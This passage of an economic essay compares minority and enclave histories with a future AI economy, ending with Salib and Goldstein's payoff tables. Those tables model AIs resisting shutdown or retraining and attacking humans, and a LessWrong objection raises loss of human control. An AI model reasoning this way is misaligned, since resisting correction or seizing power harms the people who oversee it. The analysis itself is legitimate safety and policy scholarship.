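Disease is the clearest difference between this history and the AI case, since AIs don't carry germs. Kades gives disease a much larger role than battle in the loss of Native land, although some recent scholars think earlier historians exaggerated its effects. Without epidemics, Native nations would have had more people to defend their land and could have demanded better terms. The loss of game, which made Native people poorer even where nobody attacked them, has a closer parallel. An AI economy that used up water or drove up the price of electricity could weaken people in the same way before any bargaining began.

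Population growth is a reason for greater worry. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, or about 3 per cent a year. AIs could multiply much faster, as long as they had chips and energy. But they would not each need a farm, and they might concentrate their demand on sites with cheap power. That could leave people elsewhere alone for longer, as happened with the Michigan communities.

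Assadi puts much of the blame for removal on racial ideology. AIs would not necessarily inherit anything like it, so he expects rational AIs to behave better, though he doesn't rule out AIs with nationalist ideologies. But the economic logic of removal didn't depend on hatred. In the raid-or-trade model, settlers who are indifferent to their neighbours still take the valley once they expect to lose little enough by fighting. Robots could reduce those losses further, since whoever sent them would have no soldiers' deaths to explain to voters.

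People start out electing the governments and commanding the armies that enforce property law, an advantage Native nations never had in the United States. But Native nations also began in a strong position. Around 1790 they held the military advantage across much of the interior, and the treaties of that period reflected it. The commitment problem arose because the officials who signed those treaties could not bind their successors, who governed a much stronger country forty years later.

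## Minorities who lived apart: medieval Jews, Muslim traders in India, and the Amish

Native Americans lost much of their security when settlers stopped needing their furs. Other minorities have lived for centuries beside a stronger majority that could have robbed or expelled them, and in some places the majority did neither. Jews in medieval Europe and Muslim traders in Hindu ports kept their own religion and mostly married among themselves, but they lived by selling the majority something it lacked. Their history shows how much being useful protects a weaker group, a protection that is lost when two economies stop trading. The Amish of North America come closer to economic separation, and people who argue about AI often cite them as proof that humans could simply opt out.

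### Hard to copy and hard to seize

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. The pilgrimage to Mecca created the world's largest textile market, which was closed to non-Muslims. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) asks whether this trade left Hindus and Muslims on better terms in the old ports than elsewhere.

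Jha models locals and outsiders who repeatedly decide whether to stay, work or attack one another. If both groups sell the same thing, a strong local who attacks an outsider can take his goods and frighten off a competitor. If the outsider sells something that locals can't supply, driving him away makes it scarcer and more expensive. This protects him only if locals can't copy his service or seize whatever makes it possible. He also has to share the gains, because large profits are tempting to steal.

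An invented example illustrates these conditions. Suppose a foreign merchant owns goods worth 100 gold coins, and his trade adds 10 coins a year to the town's income. If the townspeople discount future income by 5 per cent a year, his trade is worth 200 coins to them, twice what they would get by robbing him. Robbery becomes profitable if local merchants learn to replace four-fifths of his trade, because losing him would then cost the town only 2 coins a year, worth 40 coins today. It also becomes profitable if his goods grow to 300 coins while his trade is still worth 200, or if the harvest fails and hungry townspeople discount the future by 20 per cent a year, which cuts the value of his trade to 50 coins.

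Muslim sea traders met Jha's conditions. Nobody could seize their network of contacts, and Hindus couldn't replicate Mecca. Hindu merchants could take over an overland route one short stage at a time, but not a voyage across the Indian Ocean. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could join the pilgrim routes, so traders competed and local people got better prices. An Afghan army sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath in 1026, yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted land to a Muslim merchant.

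Jha identified 59 towns that had been ports in this period and counted their Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950. About 10 per cent of these towns had at least one riot, compared with 42 per cent of other towns. After adjusting for geography and earlier history, Jha found that the old ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have any. The old ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, conditions that usually go with more violence.

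Thirteen old ports whose harbours had silted up showed a similar reduction in violence, while towns that were working ports in 1907 showed none. This is evidence against other explanations for the ports' peacefulness, such as continuing trade or a more tolerant population. Jha also compared towns that became ports because they had natural harbours with towns that lacked them, and again found less violence in the ports, though these estimates are much less precise. Towns with a Mughal mint, where Hindus and Muslims had probably competed for the favour of Muslim rulers, were nearly twice as prone to riots.

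Europeans had ended Muslim dominance at sea by the early eighteenth century, so this trade cannot have protected anyone directly in 1900. Jha credits the customs and organisations that grew up around it. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community in the old port of Surat, went into businesses that many Hindus avoided, such as hardware, and paid for clinics that also treated their neighbours. In 2002, riots killed more than 324 people in Ahmedabad, a former seat of Muslim government less than 140 miles from Surat, which stayed much calmer.

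This legacy weakened over time. The old ports had earlier had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns, but between 1950 and 1995 they had about half as many. The legacy mattered most where governments had little political reason to protect Muslims, so local ties seem to have partly made up for missing state protection.

People living beside an AI economy would struggle to meet the same conditions. AIs could copy most human skills, and Jha lists land, machines and wealth among the things a stronger group can take by force. The only asset Tegmark's landowners have that is of interest to the machines is land, which would be easy to seize. A network that AIs could neither join nor replace would be a safer asset, but it is hard to think of one.

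### Cold summers and plague

The hungry town in the example has many historical counterparts. *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* covers 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. When the growing seasons of the previous five years were one standard deviation colder, a typical fluctuation, the chance of a persecution rose by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 2 per cent. The effect was strongest in weak states and in places with poor soil.

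The Black Death was a far larger shock, killing about 40 per cent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. A rumour spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. In *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019) compared plague death rates with what happened to Jewish communities in 124 towns. In 58 of these towns, or 47 per cent, Christians killed or expelled Jews.

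During the Black Death, a town whose death rate was 18.5 percentage points higher was about 17 points less likely to persecute its Jews, although one might expect the worst-hit towns to have looked hardest for someone to blame. Chance largely determined how badly the plague hit a town (Venice lost 60 per cent of its people and Milan 15 per cent), so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. Jedwab and colleagues argue that trade and credit collapsed where many people died, and that the survivors needed Jewish lenders and merchants more than before. The result also holds without the worst-hit quarter of towns, which counts against the alternative explanation that too few people were left to form a mob.

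Their evidence that usefulness itself saved lives is more mixed. In towns where Jews lent money, each extra percentage point of mortality reduced the risk of persecution by 1.4 points, compared with 0.6 elsewhere. But the same estimates put the risk at zero mortality 60 points higher in lending towns. At a death rate of 40 per cent, a lending town would still be about 28 points more likely to persecute its Jews than a town without Jewish lending, and the gap would close only at 75 per cent. Some of this difference may come from the records, since towns that recorded Jewish lending may also have been more likely to record persecution. Lending may also have increased the danger, because the people who needed lenders often owed them money and could escape the debt by killing them.

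A minority's survival depended largely on who found it useful. Strasbourg's city council valued its Jewish merchants and lenders and tried to protect them, but many guild members saw them as competitors. In February 1349 the guilds helped overthrow the council, and the new government destroyed the Jewish community within days. In Regensburg, where Jews lent to princes and the city's merchants, the Jewish community survived.

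Persecuting Jews often left the town as a whole worse off. Cities that did so grew relatively slowly over the following centuries, and some rulers soon offered tax breaks to bring Jews back. Assadi argues that removing Native Americans was against the interests of the United States, and these towns may have made a similar mistake, though their later losses did not help the Jews they had killed.

### When Protestants began to lend

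The medieval Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but tolerated Jewish lenders. Many Christians broke the rule, and some Italian bankers had special permission to lend, but lending was still the main occupation of Jews in Germany. After 1517 the Protestant Reformation split Germany. Protestants came to tolerate lending at interest and promoted schooling, so more of them could work as lenders, while Catholic areas kept the ban.

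*Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) uses this split to study what happens to a minority when the majority takes up its trade. In the July 2018 working paper version, Becker and Pascali follow 1,298 German cities from 1300 to 1700. They measure how much the frequency of killings and expulsions changed in cities that became Protestant, then subtract the change in cities that stayed Catholic. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the general decline in violence.

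After the Reformation, the chance of a persecution in any century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, a large increase given the average of 13 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before then. The number of anti-Jewish books, which Becker and Pascali identified from their titles, also rose about fourfold in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, partly because Protestant cities printed more books of every kind.

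Religion alone could explain the increase in persecution, but competition better explains where it was largest. The relative increase was at least twice as large in trading cities, where credit mattered most, and it came largely from cities where Jews had been lenders before the Reformation. The two explanations are hard to separate completely. Martin Luther, who published a violent attack on the Jews in 1543 and called for their expulsion, also attacked moneylending, and his readers may have been angriest where they knew Jewish lenders.

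Jha describes a similar change in Spain. Its rulers had relied on educated Jews as administrators, but many Jews converted to Christianity in the century before 1492, some of them by force. The converts could do the same work, which made it easier for the crown to expel those who had kept their faith.

### England's expulsion of 1290

German Jews often paid special taxes to a local ruler in return for protection. Becker and Pascali point out that this gave the ruler a reason to allow occasional violence, so that he could charge more for stopping it. In England, the king's demands eventually ruined the Jews he was protecting.

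English law treated Jews as the king's property. Royal officials recorded their loans, royal castles sheltered them during riots, and the king could tax them without asking Parliament. In 1241 Henry III demanded 20,000 marks from them, or about £13,000, which by modern estimates was around a third of everything they owned. He demanded far more over the next decade and a half.

To raise the money, lenders sold their loans cheaply to courtiers, who used them to take over the land of debtors who couldn't pay. Many knights who lost land this way blamed the Jews. Henry's son Edward I banned Jews from lending at interest in 1275, which took away most of their remaining income. A few years later his officials hanged more than 200 Jews for clipping silver from coins. By then Italian bankers were lending the crown far more than Jews could.

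In July 1290 Edward ordered all Jews, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, to leave England by 1 November. That summer Parliament granted him a tax that raised about £116,000, and historians generally think the expulsion was part of what he offered in return. The king had protected the Jews while they could pay him well, but he stopped when their enemies could pay him much more.

Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of taxation with fishing fits this case, because Henry took so much that his son had little left to collect. A human community that paid AIs for protection would face the same danger. It would also be in a weaker position than taxpayers who can vote, because the AIs would decide both the price and when to stop.

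### The Amish

The Amish are Anabaptists, who baptise only people old enough to choose their faith. European governments executed many Anabaptists in the sixteenth century. Some landlords in Alsace later welcomed Amish tenants as skilled farmers, but Louis XIV ordered the Amish out in 1712. Many Amish moved to Pennsylvania during the eighteenth century, and Europe's last Amish congregation merged with a Mennonite one in 1937.

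The Amish population in North America doubles roughly every 20 years, growing much faster than the society around it. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimated it at about 400,000 in 2024, up from about 178,000 in 2000. Families often have six or more children, and around 85 per cent of those children join the church as adults.

The separation of the Amish is mainly social. Most don't own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, but they buy steel, diesel fuel and medicines from outsiders and go to ordinary hospitals. They sell furniture, garden sheds, milk and vegetables, mostly to people who aren't Amish. In northern Indiana, about half of Amish men worked in factories before the recession of 2008, many of them building recreational vehicles, and a large number lost their jobs when sales collapsed. Because the Amish economy depends so heavily on outside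 customers, it shows little about how people would live if outsiders wanted neither their goods nor their labor.

The price of land has increased this dependence. Around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, farmland often sells for more than $20,000 an acre. At that price a 60-acre farm costs $1.2 million, and interest at 5 per cent comes to $60,000 a year. Most Amish men once farmed, but in several of the largest settlements well under a third of household heads still do. Some families have moved to cheaper land in other states, while others have opened workshops or taken jobs with outsiders.

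Developers, other farmers and the Amish themselves have bid up the price of farmland. Although nobody has seized Amish farms, parents with one farm and six children can't give each child enough land to live on. AIs that needed land for power plants or data centres could raise prices much further. Families that already owned farms could stay, but their children would find it harder to buy land, and those who made furniture instead might have no customers. Moving somewhere cheaper would help only as long as AIs left some usable land.

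### Exemptions from the law

The Amish have also needed permission to live differently. Many of them object to Social Security, the American public pension system, because they regard insurance as a failure to trust God and care for one another. In 1961 tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused to pay. Newspapers took his side, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of religious groups that opposed insurance and looked after their own dependants. The exemption covered only groups that had existed since 1950, so that nobody could found a new church to avoid the tax.

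Schooling led to a second conflict. Wisconsin fined three Amish and Mennonite fathers $5 each for keeping their teenagers out of school after eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the state had violated the fathers' religious freedom. Chief Justice Warren Burger stressed that the Amish had supported themselves and obeyed the law for generations, and suggested that few other groups could make as strong a case.

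This tolerance had limits. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish employer had to pay Social Security taxes for his workers, even though they were Amish too. The court reasoned that the tax system could not function if every religious group could refuse to pay. Congress widened the exemption six years later, which cost little because the Amish are only about 0.1 per cent of the American population.

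### Usefulness, citizenship or values?

The usefulness of the Amish explains little of this security. Other firms can make furniture and sheds, so Americans would barely notice if the Amish stopped selling them. It matters more that the Amish are not a burden, since the 1965 exemption and the 1972 ruling both relied on their ability to look after themselves.

Citizenship gives a minority property rights, access to courts and the vote, but these have not always protected it. In 1942 the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, although roughly two-thirds of them were citizens. Many families lost their farms or businesses. Japanese American farmers grew a large share of some of California's vegetables, but white farmers could grow the same crops, and some of their organisations lobbied for the removal. As in Jha's model, the minority was in most danger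 where it competed with people who could replace it.

The majority's values probably matter most for the Amish, though those values work through the law. Many Americans believe in religious freedom and admire the Amish way of life. Amish people generally avoid lawsuits and many don't vote, so outsiders did much to defend them. A Lutheran pastor organised the committee that supported the fathers in Wisconsin, and a Catholic lawyer argued their case. The same community, with the same skills, had been far less secure under Louis XIV, who did not share those values and did not have to obey a court.

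A group whose services can be copied therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on what it sells. It needs enough land of its own to support its members and their children, and courts whose rulings the stronger side obeys. It also needs political power, or allies who will use theirs when the stronger side would gain by no longer tolerating the group. The Amish have all of these to some degree, but in a country run by other humans, many of whom are also Christian. Whether AIs would be similarly inclined to protect people depends on which goals their developers select.

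Timing also seems to have mattered in the Indian ports. Hindus and Muslims built guilds, charities and joint businesses while each group still needed the other, and these institutions kept reducing violence for two centuries after the original trade had gone. People might likewise secure land rights and legal protections that outlast the demand for their work, but they would have the most bargaining power while AI companies still need human workers, customers and permission to build.

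## Mining, plantation and oil enclaves

Development economists use "enclave" to mean a modern export zone with few economic ties to its surroundings. In an enclave, a rich foreign business operates inside a poorer country, whereas medieval Jews and the Amish lived as small communities inside a larger and stronger society. The owners of the business buy most of their supplies abroad, send their profits home and pay the local government for the right to operate.

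Suppose a foreign company's copper mine exports $100 million worth of ore a year. The company spends $40 million on imported machinery and fuel, and $35 million goes to its shareholders abroad. It pays $15 million in taxes and royalties, $7 million to local workers and $3 million to local suppliers. Only $25 million of the $100 million stays in the country, and the government receives 60 per cent of that. If imported machines replaced the miners, $18 million would stay, and the government would receive five-sixths of it.

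An AI economy that needed human land could have much the same structure. Its data centres and robot factories would use local land, power and water, and their owners might want nothing else from the people nearby.

### Linkages

In 1958 the economist Albert Hirschman asked how one industry gives rise to others. A copper mine may lead someone to open a sawmill to supply it with timber, which Hirschman called a backward linkage, or a factory to turn the copper into wire, which he called a forward linkage. He later added consumption linkages, which come from workers spending their wages, and fiscal linkages, which come from the government taxing the mine and spending the money. A mine that imports its supplies, exports raw ore and employs few people has little linkage except the fiscal kind. Hirschman thought the lack of other linkages could make an enclave easier to tax, because few local people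 had a stake in defending it.

The economist Hans Singer argued in 1950 that such zones were part of the host country only geographically. Economically they belonged to the investing country, because the profits, the skilled jobs and the industries that used the raw materials were all there. He also thought that poor countries were selling the wrong things, because much of the gain from more productive factories went to their workers and owners as higher incomes, while most of the gain from more productive mines and plantations went to foreign buyers as lower prices.

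Raúl Prebisch made a related case in a United Nations report. Its English version came out in the same month as Singer's article, according to *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2012). The thesis is that raw materials become cheaper relative to manufactured goods over the long run. Economists still argue about whether they do. People who sold an AI economy anything that agents could learn to make more cheaply would face this problem, but people who sold it land probably would not, since nobody can produce much more land.

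### A dual economy that ends by absorption

*Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954) gives a more hopeful account of a modern economy growing up beside a traditional one. In its model, the traditional sector has surplus labour, meaning some people could leave the farms without reducing the harvest.

Suppose a district has 1,000 farm workers but only enough land to keep 600 busy. Families share their food, so everyone gets 10 sacks of grain a year. Lewis thought employers usually had to pay about 30 per cent more than people could earn on the land, so in this example a factory owner offers 13 sacks. Each factory worker produces goods worth 20 sacks, which leaves the owner a profit of 7. With 100 workers, the profit is 700 sacks a year. If it costs 35 sacks to equip another worker, an owner who reinvests everything can hire 20 more people the next year.

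The factory's workforce can grow by 20 per cent a year without any rise in wages, since more farmers always want a job at 13 sacks. After about eight years, the factory employs over 400 people and the surplus of farm workers is gone. Each new recruit now reduces the harvest, but each remaining farmer has more to eat, so the owner has to offer more than 13 sacks to attract anyone.

Lewis's dual economy is a transition. As the modern sector grows, it absorbs most of the traditional sector and uses up the surplus labour that keeps wages low. Many economists think Japan's surplus labour ran out around 1960.

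The period before it can be harsh. Because factory wages depend on what people can earn from farming, employers gain if farmers stay poor. Lewis wrote that plantation owners had no interest in peasants learning better methods. He accused the imperial powers in Africa of impoverishing farmers by taking their land, forcing them to work or imposing taxes they could pay only by working for wages.

Now suppose the factory owner can buy machines that cost 35 sacks each and produce 20 sacks a year without a worker. The owner keeps all 20 and, by reinvesting them, can expand by 57 per cent a year. Nobody leaves the farms, so the surplus of labour never runs out and wages never rise. Investment still drives growth, but hiring no longer spreads the gains. The owner no longer profits from keeping farmers poor, so the farmers might go on getting their 10 sacks a year indefinitely, provided that nobody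 wants their land. This arrangement could last much longer than the one Lewis described, because growth in the modern sector would not end it.

### United Fruit in Costa Rica

An enclave that does need workers can raise living standards around it, as the United Fruit Company did in Costa Rica. In 1884 the government granted land to an American contractor, Minor Keith, in return for completing a railway. Keith planted bananas beside the track to feed his workers and then tried exporting them. The company he helped to found in 1899 held about 9 per cent of the country and stayed until 1984. In 1950 it accounted for 58 per cent of Costa Rica's exports, although it employed only about one in thirty of the country's workers in the decades after the Second World War.

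In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) studied how the company affected living standards. The company had chosen flat land that suited bananas, so comparing its land with the rest of the country would be misleading. They instead compared the two sides of a stretch of the boundary that the government had redrawn in 1904 to settle a dispute. The new line followed a river, except where that would have split an existing plot. The two sides were similar in elevation, slope and temperature, and hardly anyone had lived there before the company came. The law also prohibited anyone from selling the government's side back to the company.

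Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in an earlier draft, compared nearly 9,000 households within five kilometres of this line, using censuses from 1973 to 2011. They counted a household as poor if it fell short in housing, sanitation, education or the means to support itself. Overall, 48 per cent of households were poor, and households on the company's side were about 12 percentage points less likely to be poor. The gap narrowed by more than half after 1973 but remained in 2011, 27 years after the company stopped growing bananas. In their supplement to the 2022 article, Méndez and Van Patten estimate that incomes were 9.6 per cent higher on the company's side. When they moved the line two or four kilometres in either direction, the difference in poverty disappeared, which suggests that the company caused the difference.

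The company had built hospitals, housing and schools, and between 1947 and 1963 it spent 23 per cent more per pupil than the government did. According to its annual reports from the 1920s, it needed such services to keep labourers, who kept leaving, often to pick coffee, which paid well at harvest time. One manager estimated that they stayed in his division for less than two months on average. The 1925 report recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families because the company had to "take an interest in our people" to keep them.

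Other evidence suggests that the workers' ability to leave mattered. Company districts closer to good coffee land, where people could more easily find other work, had less poverty decades later. In Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten's model of the Costa Rican economy, the company raised national welfare by 2.9 per cent, but would have lowered it by 6 per cent if workers had been half as mobile.

Workers in Costa Rica could leave partly because coffee growers, who belonged to the country's elite, wanted to hire them at harvest time. Some politicians also courted the banana workers' votes. In Colombia, soldiers prevented the company's workers from organising or leaving, and in 1928 they killed strikers in the town of Ciénaga. That area is now among the poorest in the country. The contrast fits the explanation, although Colombia differs from Costa Rica in many other ways.

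An AI enclave that employed nobody would have no need to build schools to keep workers. People could leave, but this would give them no bargaining power, because the enclave's owners would lose nothing if they did.

The company's history also casts doubt on Hirschman's idea that enclaves are easy to tax. In 1953 Guatemala's government began taking unused land from United Fruit to give to peasants, and offered to pay the low value the company had declared for tax purposes. The next year the United States backed a coup, and the new government returned the land. Historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying mattered compared with American fear of communism. Either way, the owners of an enclave with few economic ties to its host country can still have powerful allies abroad.

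### Governments that live on oil

Oil wells need even fewer workers than banana plantations, and since the 1970s much of the profit has gone to governments. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets a large share of its revenue from income like this, which foreigners usually pay and only a few people help to produce. A government may have less reason to listen to its citizens if it doesn't depend on their taxes. Historians of England and France have argued that rulers accepted parliaments because they needed taxes, as when Edward I bargained with Parliament in 1290.

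Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this claim with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries relying heavily on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after he allowed for factors such as income and religion. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs far more people for the same value of exports.

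Ross examined three possible causes and found at least some evidence for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, or they can spend more on police and soldiers. Growth from oil may also fail to give people the education and skilled jobs that often lead to demands for democracy. The political scientist John Waterbury criticized the tax argument, pointing out that heavy taxes in the Middle East had often led to revolts but rarely to pressure for democracy.

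A larger problem is that oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia's history and institutions would be very different from Denmark's even if it had no oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying how each country changes over time. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) explains that this method, known as country fixed effects, controls for lasting influences such as history and culture.

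Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals. Because a before-and-after comparison could miss a dictatorship that would have fallen without its oil, they also compared resource-rich countries with neighbours that had few resources, and reached the same conclusion.

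Andersen and Ross replied that an important change is easy to miss in two centuries of data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then many governments took over their oil industries just as prices soared. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely after that change. If they are right, an enclave affects politics most when its profits go to the government.

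Even then, the effect varies by place. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours. Dunning argues that wealthy families have less to fear from elections when the government can pay for schools and pensions with oil money instead of taxing their estates. The evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies.

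### Norway before and after oil

Norway discovered a large oil field in the North Sea in 1969. By the mid-1990s, fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of its national income, not far behind Venezuela's 19 per cent. Norway remained a democracy, taxed oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and saved much of the money in a public fund, which is now worth over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

Other countries may find this hard to copy. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised Norway's finance ministry, pointed out that when the country found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine (2025) quote this as a warning in *The Intelligence Curse*, their essay series about AI. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries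 with fairly strong democracies did not.

A poor country can manage this too. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names Botswana alongside Norway as a success. Botswana was very poor when it became independent in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. It has held regular elections since independence.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could do to many countries what oil has done to the worst-governed rentier states. In their view, governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. AI that could do all human work would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

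Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and raises a child's lifetime earnings by $100,000. If the government collects 30 per cent of this in tax, it gets back $30,000, so even a completely selfish ruler would pay for it. If competition from AI cut the increase in earnings to $20,000, the government would get back only $6,000. Schooling would then depend on voters, or on a ruler who cared about children for other reasons.

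Rulers of oil states can make very different choices. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they have reason to fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion.

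Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in several ways. Oil-rich rulers still need human soldiers and officials, but AI could replace them too, and surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them, whereas AI would keep improving. Drago and Laine therefore want to strengthen democratic institutions and develop AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them.

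Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme scenario in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. He considers this outcome unlikely but very damaging.

### Where oil is a poor guide to AI

Oil and AI both require a lot of capital and few workers, so both can make a government rich without help from most of its citizens. But the evidence on oil is too mixed to support a prediction that people will inevitably become poor or lose their political rights. Many of the countries developing AI also have long-established democratic institutions, as Norway did when it found oil.

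Ordinary people may also need only a tiny share of an AI economy. If AI raised output from $20,000 to $2 million per person, a government could pay everyone $20,000 a year with 1 per cent of the total. A little goodwill or fear of unrest might be enough to persuade it to. But Equatorial Guinea is a reason for caution, because its government could have afforded to save many more children than it did.

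In other respects, AI could be harder to manage than oil. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government still depends on its citizens for much of the rest. We can learn little from Norway about a country that gets 90 per cent of its revenue from machines. Norway could also tax oil heavily because nobody can move an oil field to another country. A data centre is hard to move once built, but a company can run its software elsewhere and build its next data centre where taxes are lower. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI to support its people might fall behind its rivals.

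Dunning's explanation for Latin America might not apply either. Landowners and industrialists there could accept democracy because voters could fund public spending from oil those elites didn't own. In an automated economy, the wealthiest people would probably own the AI companies, so voters who wanted better schools or pensions would have to tax the people who might otherwise have tolerated elections.

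The comparison also assumes that people remain in charge of the AI. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerously capable, and that humans might lose control of it altogether. Oil cannot act for itself, so governments have only had to bargain with the companies that extract it. AI agents that owned the data centres might refuse to pay any taxes.

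## Property rights for AIs as protection for human property

AI systems cannot legally own property today. They are themselves the property of their developers, who may copy, retrain or delete them. Several writers propose giving AIs property rights in order to protect human property. They argue that AIs with property of their own would have a reason to leave human property alone, because they too would lose if property stopped being safe. One proposal works only while AIs want to hire people, while another should work even if human labour becomes worthless.

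### Why a right to exist is not enough

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. A developer gains by replacing a system that shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. Being switched off would stop the first system from achieving its own goals, so it has reason to resist, and the police or the army would then side with the developer. Each party does best to disable the other permanently, because an attack that falls short would provoke retaliation.

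The article treats this as a two-player game between AIs and humans. In each cell below, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. AIs therefore do better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which is a prisoner's dilemma. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

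A right not to be shut down, the obvious remedy, would stop developers from deleting an AI or rewriting its goals, but they could still make it work for them all day. Salib and Goldstein call this "exploiting" the AI, and it would replace attack as the hostile option for humans.

| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

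With these numbers, the right prevents a war. An exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, and humans get more from exploiting an obedient AI than from leaving it alone. But this peace requires people to keep exploiting AIs. If people became kinder and left AIs to pursue their own goals, the AIs' best option would be to attack.

The peace also depends on the starting payoffs. The right transferred 1,500 from humans to AIs. It has to transfer more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and it must leave humans with more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting. It can do both only if a surprise attack by humans was originally worth more than 4,000. If the attack was worth 3,999, the two sides still face a prisoner's dilemma, but no right of this kind can resolve it.

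Even if a right worked in theory, AIs might not believe it would last. Humans would lose exactly what AIs gained from it, so humans would benefit from repealing it later, and AIs would have reason to expect that. If AIs are growing stronger, humans also have the same reason to strike early that a declining state has against a rising rival.

### Contracts and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. The table shows what a buyer and a seller each get from one small deal, with and without a court to enforce it.

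| | No court (buyer / seller) | Court (buyer / seller) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Both perform | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Without a court, humans and AIs don't trade, because each side does best to cheat. They couldn't use a contract to promise not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to sue in. But courts can enforce small deals, so that each side does best to keep its word. After 1,667 deals, each has a total payoff of 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack.

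| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Both sides now do best if they trade, but war is still possible. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so fear alone can start a war that neither side wants. This situation is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. The danger is part of the article's case for changing the law, because publicly granting AIs rights would give them evidence that humans intend to trade.

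The result also depends on the model's assumption that an attack at any point wipes out whatever a side has gained from trade. A real attacker would keep its earlier gains, so the fair comparison is between an attack and the trades still to come. The article leaves out discounting (valuing later gains less) and says that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But discounted gains add up to a limited sum, however long trade continues. If the two sides trade once a week, all their future trades are worth more than 5,000 only to a side that discounts the future by less than about 3 per cent a year. If they trade every day, the limit is about 20 per cent.

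A chance that trade will end has the same effect as discounting. If the two sides trade weekly and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that AIs stop needing people, future trades are worth only about 1,480 to each side, and a surprise attack is tempting again. The payoffs are invented, so these rates aren't forecasts. But the example suggests that the protection could fail while people still had jobs, as soon as AIs expected those jobs to disappear.

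### The limits that Salib and Goldstein accept

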